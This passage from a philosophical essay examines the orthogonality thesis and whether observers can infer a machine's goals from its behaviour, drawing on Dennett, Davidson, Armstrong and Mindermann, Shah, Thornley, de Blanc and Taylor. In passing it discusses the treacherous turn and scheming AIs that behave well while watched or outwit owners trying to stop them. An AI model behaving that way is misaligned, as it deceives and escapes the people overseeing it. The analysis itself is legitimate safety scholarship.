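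Most readers recoil from that. Street answers in part that reasons in general may differ from moral reasons. A commenter on exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013) inferred that, if we distinguish the two, Caligula can have every reason to do what he does and still not be good. The commenter left open whether Caligula would be immoral or, like a shark or crocodile "but smarter", outside morality altogether.

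Street agrees with Korsgaard that valuing an end involves taking yourself to have reason to use the means to it, and that someone who didn't do this wouldn't be valuing anything. But she denies that this tells us what to value. So Street can defend a machine that really values paperclips, but not one that is more like the radio man. The usual description of the paperclip maximiser doesn't specify which kind of machine it is.

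A weakness of her method is that it can make a strange preference intelligible by turning it into an ordinary one. Street's Indy is a variant of Parfit's man. Parfit's man minds pain as usual once Tuesday comes, but Indy doesn't. To make Indy intelligible, she supposes that his mind changes in a regular cycle, so that on Tuesdays he feels pain with the detachment of a monk walking on hot coals and doesn't really suffer. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that Indy now has an ordinary preference for having his pains when they won't make him suffer. To find out whether he is indifferent to suffering just because it falls on a Tuesday, we should offer him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and agony on Tuesday, with a machine to make sure that he fully suffers, even if it has to convince him that it's Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering,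 he is sane but never had that indifference, and if he chooses the agony, he is as baffling as Parfit's man.

When we try to imagine a paperclip maximiser from the inside, we might suppose that it finds the clips beautiful, or feels a collector's satisfaction as the heap grows. This makes the maximiser easier to understand but changes its goal. An agent that loved beautiful wire might be content with something other than paperclips, and a collector might lose interest if paperclips became too common.

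### What we lose if it is only effective

So the risk argument doesn't need to appeal to reasons, but the division between means and ends was attractive partly because it seemed to make a superior mind familiar. People know from their own planning what it is like to want something and look for a way to get it, and they hoped to understand the machine in the same way. If the machine might be no more of an agent than a thermostat is, they need to know how much of that understanding still applies.

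The forecast about convergent goals still holds, because we can state it without mentioning reasons. Many outcomes are easier to bring about with more matter and energy under control. A system that reliably selects whatever makes its outcome more likely will therefore often select actions that bring more matter and energy under control. This is a claim about the system's effectiveness, and it has the same exceptions as before.

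People can also plan for goals they don't share. The alien in Yudkowsky's example, who pays for paperclips, could hire a human manager who thinks paperclips are pointless and still get an excellent factory. What Wallace calls cleverness is the same ability. To this extent, our planning is a guide to the machine's, whether or not the machine has reasons.

But the manager can ask the alien what counts as a paperclip. When we know why someone wants a thing, we can usually tell what would satisfy them in cases nobody has discussed. A colleague who wants paperclips to hold her files together has no use for molecule-sized clips or clips fused into a solid block, but she would accept a stapler. Anscombe's listener wanted this kind of knowledge when he asked about the mud. Dried mud won't do if the man wants it for its smell, nor will mud from somewhere else if he wants it as a symbol of his home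 village.

A bare goal has no further purpose that would help us predict what satisfies it. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser might or might not count molecule-sized clips, depending on how it happens to classify objects, and we can't predict that from knowing what paperclips are for. The word "paperclip" makes the goal sound more familiar than it is, because we hear it as people who use paperclips. This uncertainty hardly affects the warning, since a machine that wants vast numbers of any such object will need raw materials. It matters much more to someone who hopes to choose a harmless goal for a machine, or to bargain with one, because they have to know what the machine would accept as success.

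## Can an observer tell a mind's goals from its reasoning?

If the visitor on his way to the airport missed his flight, he might not be able to tell whether his friend had wanted that or had got lost. He would probably decide that she had got lost, because he knows her and people seldom want their friends to miss flights. Nobody would have such background knowledge about a superintelligence, and no rules would define its goal the way the rules of chess define Kasparov's.

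The division between means and ends assumes that there is a fact about which part of a mind is reasoning and which is goals. To use the division for forecasting, an observer must also be able to discover that fact, and the obvious place to look is the machine's behaviour.

### Treating a thing as a rational agent

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways people usually predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we work it out from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its designers intended. This is how almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, though if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we have to go back to physics. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We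 work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want, and we predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

Dennett has rules for working out what an agent ought to believe and want. We credit the agent with every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. We can attribute false beliefs too, but they need a special explanation. For example, a man in a bar once telephoned a biologist to settle a bet and asked whether rabbits are birds. When the biologist said no, the man said "Damn!" and hung up. Dennett thinks we would need to hear some explanation before accepting that the man had really believed rabbits are birds. We start by assuming that the agent wants survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain, procreation and entertainment, and bizarre or harmful desires also need a special explanation.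 We also start by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, and revise downward.

Attributing beliefs and desires lets us predict what people do nearly all the time, and it also works on chess computers, thermostats and clams. Dennett concludes that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way, over a wide range, really has beliefs and desires. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne finds in the writings of Dennett and Donald Davidson the bold conjecture that, under ideal conditions, our best judgement of what someone believes and wants cannot differ from the truth. If this is right, a machine can't have a goal that an ideal interpreter would miss.

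An ordinary interpreter could still misread a paperclip maximiser. She would start by assuming that it wants to survive, and its behaviour would usually fit that assumption. Dennett observes that once someone mentions survival or comfort, people normally stop asking why. But survival is only an instrumental goal for this machine, so an interpreter who stopped asking would expect it to protect itself even when it could get more paperclips by letting itself be destroyed.

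An observer could ask the machine what it wants, but she would have to assume that it was answering honestly. People use language to express desires nobody could have guessed, such as Dennett's order for a two-egg mushroom omelette with a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, and a machine could likewise say that it wants paperclips. But whether it has a reason to be honest depends on its goals.

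### Charity and the Martians

Davidson went further than Dennett's practical advice. His principle of charity, which *Untranslatable Languages* (Mantykoski, 2006) defends, requires interpreters to assume that speakers are mostly right about the world around them. Suppose a stranger says the same unfamiliar word whenever it starts to rain. An interpreter would naturally guess that it means "rain". It could also mean "snow", if the stranger mistakes rain for snow every time, but an interpreter who took that possibility seriously for every word could never begin to translate. Interpreters can identify mistakes only after they have found a good deal of agreement. Davidson therefore held that charity is not optional, and that to understand other people "we must count them right on most matters".

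As *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge* (2025) explains, Davidson thought that interpreting people as mostly right determines what their beliefs are about, as well as being a method for finding out what they believe. A creature that nobody could interpret this way would therefore have no beliefs at all, rather than strange hidden ones.

The paperclip maximiser passes this test easily, because it has accurate beliefs about steel and factories and one odd desire for a familiar object. A machine is harder to interpret when we have no words for its ends. It might move gravel around a desert for centuries. Every move might be a brilliant step towards an arrangement that no human could see the point of, or the machine might be broken. We recognise skill by seeing that the means fit the end, so an observer with no idea of the end can't tell which is true. If we extend Davidson's principle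 from beliefs to desires, as Dennett does when he tells us to attribute the desires a system ought to have, there may not even be a difference between the brilliant machine and the broken one.

That conclusion seems too strong, because an observer can recognise a machine's means without recognising its ends. If the gravel machine also builds solar panels, repairs itself and outwits people who try to stop it, she has good evidence of skill, just as the people who found superconducting cables in the alien machine did. She could tell from the convergent goals that she was dealing with a planner, though not what it was planning for. She would have no evidence only if the machine's means were as foreign to her as its ends.

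The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 1987 that there could be minds whose thoughts we can't grasp. As Mantykoski reports the argument, cats can presumably think some simple thoughts but can't think about complex numbers, and humans only happen to be the cleverest creatures around. So creatures could evolve whose thoughts are as closed to us as ours are to cats. Williamson imagines superintelligent Martians who speak fluent English but tell us that only their more childish expressions have English equivalents. Davidson's view implies that we could in principle translate everything they say. Williamson replies that this view either ties truth to human abilities or makes every speaker potentially omniscient.

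Mantykoski answers by separating intelligence from rationality. Intelligence comes in degrees, and some people could never follow a research article on quantum chromodynamics even though it is written in English. But being rational enough to have a language is not a matter of degree. If the Martians use their words to say true and false things about the world, they could add those words to English, and we could learn them in principle, even if we were too stupid to in practice. If they instead communicate in a way that has nothing to do with truth, they are not using a language, and "all bets are off" about what they are doing. Mantykoski accepts that every speaker is potentially omniscient, but only in principle, and sees no harm in that.

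This may rescue Davidson, but being interpretable "in principle" doesn't help someone who has to deal with the Martians. Byrne's ideal interpreter is an idealised human being, and what it could discover depends on how far we idealise. An interpreter as clever as the machine might discover its goals, and there would then be a fact about what they are, but no actual person would know it. Williamson's example of the cat also supports his side more than Mantykoski allows. A cat can't find out what its owner wants from a crossword, but the owner still wants to finish it. Davidson can say that other people could interpret the owner. But the Martians could presumably interpret one another too, so this reply requires at most that each mind has some possible interpreter, who needn't be human.

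In the abstract of *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement* (2004), Williamson rejects Davidson's rule of interpreting people so that as many of their beliefs as possible are true, and suggests maximising what they *know* instead. Davidson's rule might favour an interpretation that credited Stone Age people with many truths of quantum mechanics, though they had no way of knowing any. To apply Williamson's rule to a machine, we would look at its sensors and its data. That would help us work out its beliefs, but its goals aren't knowledge of anything, so an observer who got all its beliefs right could still be wrong about what it wanted.

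### Tea, coffee and the planner

When a prediction from the intentional stance fails, the observer has to decide whether the agent had a false belief, an unexpected desire or a lapse in reasoning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed how serious this problem is for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer watches people and tries to infer what they want so that it can help them.

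They describe a person using two components. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every possible situation, so p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's rationality, irrationality and bias. They then suppose that the observer knows the whole policy and can therefore predict everything the person will ever do. The observer still has to work out which planner and which reward function produced the policy.

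For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One example is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose an agent takes tea whenever someone offers it tea or coffee. Three of the many possible explanations, built from pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann use in their proofs, are:

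| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: take whatever scores highest | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Perverse: take whatever scores lowest | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Fixed rule: take tea, whatever the scores | 0 | 0 | Tea |

The first agent likes tea, the second prefers coffee but always acts against its own wishes, and the third has no preference. Offering them more drinks doesn't help us tell them apart, because we can reverse the score of every drink and also reverse the planner, and the choices stay the same. Asking them doesn't help either, because the second agent will say it prefers tea if, by its own standard, it would benefit from people knowing that it prefers coffee.

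Researchers already knew of other, milder ambiguities. If we double every score or add 5 to each, the agent's preferences stay the same, so it doesn't matter which version we choose. Some others go away if we watch a perfectly rational agent in enough different situations, but this one remains however many we watch.

A helper that guesses wrong can do a lot of harm. Suppose the right drink is worth 1 to the agent and the wrong one −1, and the helper doesn't know which is right. Always serving tea loses 2 points if the agent wants coffee. Tossing a coin loses 1 point on average whichever drink the agent wants, which is half the worst possible loss, and no other method has a smaller worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its loss at least half as large as the largest possible.

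But someone who only wants a forecast can ignore all this. All three agents take tea, so a café manager can stock up on tea without knowing which agent is coming. The difference matters to people who want to please the agent or bargain with it, and it matters if the agent changes. If someone corrects the second agent's perverse planner, that agent will switch to coffee, while the first will keep drinking tea. The question of what a machine would do if it became more intelligent and kept its goal is about this kind of change.

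Real observers also see only part of a policy. An agent that has taken tea a hundred times might be following a rule to take the left-hand cup, and an observer can't tell until the coffee is on the left. Bostrom's treacherous turn presents the same difficulty on a larger scale, because an AI that cooperates while it is weak may be doing so only until it is strong enough to pursue other goals.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

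Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work for telling a mind's goals from its reasoning. Most people would reject the perverse coffee-lover, which sounds absurd, because the tea-lover is a simpler explanation. Scientists do something similar whenever many theories fit their data.

They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, as AIXI does with possible worlds. Running a pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits a policy can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. The fixed-rule pair consists of that description, a reward of zero and a few extra lines of code, so it is about as short as any pair can be. Similar reasoning applies to a planner that always takes the highest-scoring action, with a reward of 1 for doing exactly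 what the agent does and 0 for doing anything else, and to the perverse version of that pair.

The true explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer than the fixed-rule one. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account would have to separate how much each person likes chocolate from how easily irrelevant numbers sway them, and do the same for every other such bias. In an invented example, the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, the fixed-rule pair 1,020 and the true pair 1,300. If every extra bit halves a pair's weight, the true pair gets almost no weight compared with the fixed-rule pair.

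Even if the true planner and scores made the shortest program, reversing both would add only a few characters. A preference for simplicity therefore gives little protection against concluding that people want the opposite of what they actually want.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved only part of this. The lengths depend on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true pair is a single character, so they have to assume a "reasonable" one. They argue, but do not prove, that the true pair is long. For instance, they point out that cultures and individuals disagree about which behaviour is rational, and that a person's answer can change with the order of the questions.

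Their argument about length also fits people better than it fits a superintelligence. A near-perfect planner with a simple goal might have a short true description, such as "find whatever leads to the most paperclips, and do it." But the fixed-rule pair can use the same description as its rule. The planner would then specify the paperclips, and the reward function would be zero everywhere. For such a machine, the true pair would be about as simple as the false ones rather than more complex, so simplicity would still not pick it out.

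### Everything maximises something

Assuming that the machine is rational is not enough to identify its goals. It rules out the perverse planner, but not the rational planner that gets a reward for doing exactly what it does. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, uses the same construction to show that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The function gives an action 1 point if it is what the agent would do after a given history, and 0 otherwise. A robot that only twitches therefore scores the maximum at every moment, and so does an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with the letter A.

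We therefore can't predict what a machine will do just from knowing that it maximises *some* utility function. We can't even conclude that it will seek resources, since the robot can twitch without them. Shah adds that such a machine could even be intelligent in a sense, because it might contain an excellent model of the world that never affected its actions. Shah agrees that nobody would build one, but that is a fact about builders, which we can't deduce from the machine's intelligence.

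People often try to draw further conclusions from what they call coherence theorems. The usual claim, which Yudkowsky and Soares make, is that an agent wastes opportunities unless it behaves as if it had a utility function. The standard example is an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. If it will pay a penny each time it swaps a fruit for one it prefers, a trader can offer it three swaps that leave it with its original fruit and three fewer pennies.

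In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) examined the theorems people cite and found that none supports the general claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility calculation if and only if they meet four conditions. Their theorem does not cover losing money or opportunities. Arguments like the one about fruit are separate and need further assumptions.

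Thornley concentrates on completeness, the condition that an agent must either prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, but they may well still have no preference. Suppose this person has the egg and the dollar. Because they have no preference, they swap both for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. They are back where they started, minus a dollar. But they can avoid this with a policy of never taking anything worse than an option they have already turned down. They would then refuse the second swap and keep the album, which they don't mind doing. So an agent can lack a utility function without letting anyone exploit it.

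The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends all four conditions, objected in the comments on Thornley's essay that the dollar is already gone by the second swap, so the agent then has no reason to refuse the egg. Thornley replied that the essay concerns what advanced machines will do, not what rationality requires, and that a machine might well follow the policy because it prevents losses. Another commenter pointed out that working out a preference between every pair of options takes computation, so a real agent may do better to leave some gaps in its preferences.

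The theorems may still tell us something about agents that care about outcomes. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* replies to Shah that these arguments describe a pressure on agents, even though they don't prove that every agent has goals. An agent that cares about fruit and notices that its choices are circular has a reason to make its preferences consistent. The twitching robot has no such reason, because it isn't losing anything it cares about.

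Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument but thinks it misses a connection, which is that when modelling a system as maximising a utility function is a good idea, the system's behaviour will also seem goal-directed. The robot's utility function is a list of its twitches with a point beside each one, so it is useless to anyone who doesn't already have the list. By contrast, knowing that Kasparov wants to win lets us predict the result of games he hasn't played. Whether a utility function helps an observer predict new behaviour is therefore a reasonable test of whether a system is steering towards something, but it can't distinguish the tea-lover from the perverse coffee-lover, because both steer towards the same cup.

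### What could break the tie

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small number would be enough. Dennett's list of basic desires and his rule of first assuming perfect rationality would both qualify.

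Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they make random mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If tea is worth 1 more than coffee, the agent takes tea about 73 per cent of the time, and if it is worth 2 more, about 88 per cent. An observer can then infer the values from the percentages. But people also make the same mistake repeatedly, so an observer using this formula could wrongly conclude that someone who always takes the first item on a menu loves that item.

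It is more reasonable to assume that a superintelligence plans well than that we do. The observer would also have to assume that the machine's goal concerns outcomes in the world, to rule out utility functions like the twitching robot's. Even then, the machine might be a schemer, and the more competent we assume it is, the less we can rely on what it does in front of us.

Knowing how people made the system can also help. Engineers who wrote a chess program by hand know which lines of code score a position and which search for moves. They learn less from training a neural network. They usually grade it on results, and a network whose behaviour achieved nothing would get poor grades, so they have reason to expect the trained network's behaviour to achieve something. But two networks that behave identically get the same grades even if their goals differ. To judge which of the two they had trained,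 the engineers would need to know what kind of mechanism training tends to produce.

An observer could also examine the mind's internal reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favor her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

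Now suppose we can read the program that Alice runs. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* a half. A reader can see at once which Alice wants the money. (We could also watch her play when she knows Bob's cards, but to interpret what we saw we would again need assumptions about how she reasons.)

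The reader has to trust that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. A brain or a trained network has no labels, so someone also has to interpret its internal states. Still, finding a state that rises and falls with Alice's chances, and that changes her decision when somebody alters it, provides evidence that isn't available from her behaviour at the table.

Inspection might also show that the machine has no separate parts for its goal and its planning, as Belrose and Pope expect. Saying that it wants paperclips would then only summarize what it does. That summary would be good enough for forecasting the machine as it is now, but much less reliable after an upgrade. The forecaster would have to assume that the engineers had improved the planning and left the goal alone, even though they had no way to change one without changing the other.

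## Is the reasoning half as familiar, and as free of values, as it looks?

People who know nothing about a superintelligence's goals still expect it to reason like a human planner, only much better. Some writers doubt this because they think superior reasoning might differ from ours in kind. Others think that all but the simplest reasoning relies on values of its own, so improving a machine's planning might also change its goal.

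### A mind without a self

Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, asks how much sense we can make of a mind that is superior to ours in kind. He sets aside machines that engineers could build by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous, much as Vinge set aside weak superhumanity. He begins with Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it, because we don't share its form of life. A superior AI would presumably be harder to understand than a lion. Shanahan thinks we may be able to form only one meaningful idea of such a mind, and he reaches it by looking for a limitation in our own.

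The limitation Shanahan finds is our habit of dividing the world into a subject who has experiences and the objects outside it. Infants can't distinguish how things seem from how they are, but older children can, and so they learn that they can be wrong. Anyone who knows this can wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything might be an illusion. Only the "I" who is doubting seems impossible to doubt, and philosophers have argued ever since about how this "I" relates to the brain. Drawing on the later Wittgenstein and Zen Buddhism, Shanahan thinks we can overcome the limitation if we stop looking for a hidden fact about the self. He calls a mind that has fully absorbed this "post-reflective". Few people, if any, have managed it, because human brains evolved to protect one individual.

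An AI might find it easier to do without the idea of a lasting self. Shanahan adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Campbell about intelligent creatures that split like amoebas and merge again, passing on their memories. If they stayed whole long enough to finish a train of thought, they could do science together. But they would have little use for the idea of a lasting self, and they might conclude only that there is thought, where Descartes concluded "I think". Software is easier to copy and merge than an animal.

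Shanahan expects the motives of a post-reflective AI to fit neither of the usual stereotypes, the benevolent machine and the psychopathic one. Questions about its own survival would no longer matter to it. He also sees no reason to expect it to reproduce or improve itself. If it did neither, Good's intelligence explosion would stop there.

But the convergent goals don't depend on a sense of self. A mind that thought "there is a plan to make paperclips" instead of "I plan to make paperclips" would still need materials such as steel. Bostrom had already allowed that the survival of a particular program might matter little, as long as something kept pursuing the goal. Shanahan's AI keeps the practical ability to tell itself from others and gives up only the metaphysical idea of a self.

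Splitting and merging make a machine's goals harder to talk about, because a forecaster who asks what "it" wants is assuming that there is one lasting agent. Suppose one program gives 1 point to each paperclip, another gives 1 point to each digit of pi, and the two merge. The old scores don't determine how many digits a paperclip is worth to the merged program. If the first program had given 2 points to each paperclip, it would have made all the same choices, but adding its scores to the other program's would then make paperclips count twice as much. So even someone who knew both original goals exactly could not work out the merged goal without knowing how the merging works.

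Shanahan also suggests that the post-reflective condition may lie on the only path to minds beyond ours. He reasons that sophisticated thought may require a highly integrated system, that such a system could suffer, and that it would seek release from suffering once it understood how. Each step is speculative, and he says he isn't making empirical predictions. He accepts that stupid but powerful machines that copied themselves could turn the world into paperclips, and that destructive AIs might never get past the stage of Descartes. Still, he gives a fuller picture of a mind that our everyday psychology might describe badly, whereas Bostrom mentioned only in passing that an AI might have nothing like beliefs or desires.

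### No single ladder

The orthogonality thesis is about "any level of intelligence", and Bostrom's graph has an axis for it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that intelligence is the sort of thing that has levels. They define it as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general the more kinds of goal and environment it covers. There are a huge number of both, and no neutral way to list them or to decide how much each should count. Here are some invented scores for two systems:

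| | Mathematics | Persuasion | Repairing machines | Average, equal weights | Average, mathematics counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| System B | 40 | 60 | 60 | 53 | 50 |

System B is more intelligent if the three tasks count equally, but System A is if mathematics counts for half and the other two for a quarter each. Neither set of weights is the correct one. Even Good's intelligence explosion needs a single scale, because intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it is one quantity.

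Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" if it resembles ours and "strange" if it doesn't. They expect AI to be strange, combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier may recognise objects in many different conditions but mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggest that such programs respond consistently to features of the picture that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which we don't regard as proof that humans are stupid. They think we will probably keep some advantages over machines as long as our architecture differs from theirs.

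This makes it riskier to predict a machine's behaviour by asking what an extremely good planner would do, because we tend to imagine a planner who is good at every part of the plan. A strange planner might design a flawless factory but overlook that its owners can cut off the power, or it might outwit its owners in a way no human would have thought of. The weak player could trust Kasparov to win because chess has one measure of success and Kasparov had a long record of games.

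Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace many disagreements about AI to two views that researchers seldom state. Realists hold that intelligence is a single universal capacity, which science can discover and use to compare systems. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter expressed this view in a formula:

intelligence of an agent = sum, over all environments, of (weight of the environment) × (reward the agent can expect to earn there)

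Pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each dependent on a particular kind of body and surroundings, with no common measure for them all. A desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions. This works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. A realist can say that ants and forest animals have different solutions to the same problem of finding the way. A pluralist replies that "finding the way" is a category that human observers impose on both.

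On the realist view, a "level" is a position on the universal scale, and the orthogonality thesis means what it appears to mean. But Legg and Hutter's formula makes an agent's level depend partly on its goal. A paperclip maximiser in an environment that rewards winning at Go won't try to win unless winning leads to paperclips. It would get little reward in most environments, and so a low score, however well it could plan. A defender of the thesis could repair the measure by asking how well the agent would do if the reward were paperclips, which comes closer to what Bostrom means by instrumental reason.

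On the pluralist view, there is no single scale of intelligence, so the thesis has no clear meaning. Its defenders could say instead that more or less any combination of abilities could go with more or less any final goal. That version is easier to attack, because a critic needs to find only one important ability that brings a goal with it, as Railton tried to do with ethical learning. Some comparisons are still possible without a scale. A system that beats people at every task is ahead of them however the tasks are weighted, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only superiority in virtually all domains. Müller and Cannon complained that the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, and a pluralist would say the word has many more.

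Pluralism also has a problem, because if every successful way of coping counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that pluralists ask instead about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to particular other agents. They expect realists to worry most about superintelligence and pluralists about harms in particular settings. But people who argue that AI poses an existential risk can also ask the pluralist's question, since their argument requires a machine that could defeat us but doesn't require scoring its intelligence.

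### When the old concepts run out

A mind needs concepts to represent its goal, and learning can change those concepts. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose utility function scores states in its model of the world, or "ontology". If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the function may not apply to the new states. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the agent has to resolve it before it can plan.

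In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the basic description. Human engineers who learn quantum physics go on heating rooms because they know what the warmth is for, but an agent that has only the goal doesn't have that knowledge to guide it.

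It could avoid the crisis by having goals only about its own inputs, as AIXI does, since those stay the same when its theory changes. de Blanc rejects this for a familiar reason, that the inputs only stand in for what the designers want. He proposes translating the goal. For each state in the new model, the agent works out which old state corresponds to it, or how probable each candidate is, and gives the new state the matching utility:

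utility of a new state = sum, over the old states, of (probability that it corresponds to that old state) × (utility of the old state)

A program finds the correspondence by searching for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end but can't tell the middle positions apart. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old middle ones. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

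The example becomes less comfortable if the agent instead wanted to stand in the second position from the left. Under the same translation, the second position in the longer corridor is still worth 1 point, but the third is now worth about 0.5. The agent now gives some value to a position it had never considered, because of how the program matched the two maps.

de Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Its difficulty for the orthogonality thesis is that the old goal can't choose the translation. Häggström's paperclip maximiser keeps its goal because it judges every change by the number of paperclips. If its concept of a paperclip breaks down, each possible translation gives a different number, and the machine needs some other way to decide which number to maximise.

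How much this matters probably depends on the goal. A new theory has to account for what people already observe, so people still cared about tables after learning that they are mostly empty space. Similarly, a machine that wants paperclips could still recognise ordinary ones, although it might have to decide about odd cases. A machine whose goal was to save souls would have a much bigger problem if it concluded that souls don't exist.

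### Neither independent nor tied

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) rejects both Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis and a "diagonality thesis", on which final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks that becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones, and that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve and values that stay the same.

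One of her arguments starts from the fact that exact expected-utility reasoning takes too much computation for any limited mind in a complicated world. She concludes that unintelligent agents have untidy preferences, while intelligent ones tend to make theirs consistent so that nobody can exploit them. Thornley's objections to coherence theorems weaken the claim about intelligent agents. Even if that claim is right, it concerns the form of an agent's values more than their content, because a desire for paperclips can be as consistent as a desire for staples.

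Another argument is that a difference in beliefs can offset a difference in values. Suppose two people are deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The second thinks rain is more likely than the first does, but cares half as much about everything that happens in the rain, so the two may make the same choice.

| | Chance of rain | Carrying it (if rain / if dry) | Leaving it (if rain / if dry) | Expected utility of carrying | Expected utility of leaving |
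|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1/3 | −3 / −3 | −12 / 0 | −3 | −4 |
| Second person | 1/2 | −1.5 / −3 | −6 / 0 | −2.25 | −3 |

Both people carry the umbrella, and they would agree about any other choice too, because the second person's expected utilities are always three-quarters of the first's. Taylor reasons that if we can redescribe a difference in values as a difference in beliefs, and nobody thinks beliefs are independent of intelligence, then values probably aren't either.

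This conclusion seems hasty. A weather forecast would multiply both people's odds of rain by the same factor, so they would keep making the same choices as each other however many forecasts they heard. We can treat the difference in their starting odds as a difference in values rather than beliefs, and ordinary learning doesn't change that difference. A defender of the orthogonality thesis could say that this is how a fixed goal behaves.

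Taylor answers that real reasoners revise their starting points too, because they can't work out all the consequences of their beliefs at once. Her model is logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It works like a betting market in which more and more programs bet on the statements and a theorem-prover settles the bets. Some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof, so nothing forces their prices to one correct value. But those prices still move as betting continues, usually becoming more consistent with the other prices. If an agent's values behaved the same way, they could change but wouldn't have to converge.

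It is harder to say whether a machine's values have to behave like that. An engineer might try to keep the paperclip count in a separate part of the program that reflection never affects. Taylor doubts that this would last, because a system that searches through enough possible programs may find one that has its own goals and takes over. She also expects ontological change to affect the separate part. She suggests that paperclips are a natural thing to care about at around the human level of intelligence and an increasingly unnatural one above it.

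She accepts Yudkowsky's example of the alien who pays for paperclips but draws a different lesson from it. A more intelligent person would revise their opinion of which aliens were likely to pay and what those aliens would count as a paperclip, so their efforts would not stay fixed either. Yudkowsky could reply that such a person has changed only their means. She guesses that intelligence and values are about "3 degrees off" from diagonal, though she admits she isn't sure what question she is answering with this number.

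In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai pointed out that it matters as much as ever which superintelligence we build, as long as superintelligences don't all end up with the same values and we could accept only some of those values. Taylor says her thesis does not imply that superintelligences will be good. Her thesis does more to weaken the hope that we could give a machine human values and that it would keep them as it grows.

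*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum essay that accepts Taylor's position and tries to go further, objects that the paperclip maximiser is used for two purposes. It illustrates that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, which the essay accepts, but it also brings in the assumption that "a dumb target is stable under open-ended reflection". Häggström's mechanism is a reason to believe that assumption while the machine's concepts stay the same. Once they change, the argument also requires a theory of how the old goal translates into the new concepts, which nobody has yet supplied.

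### Can intelligence work without values?

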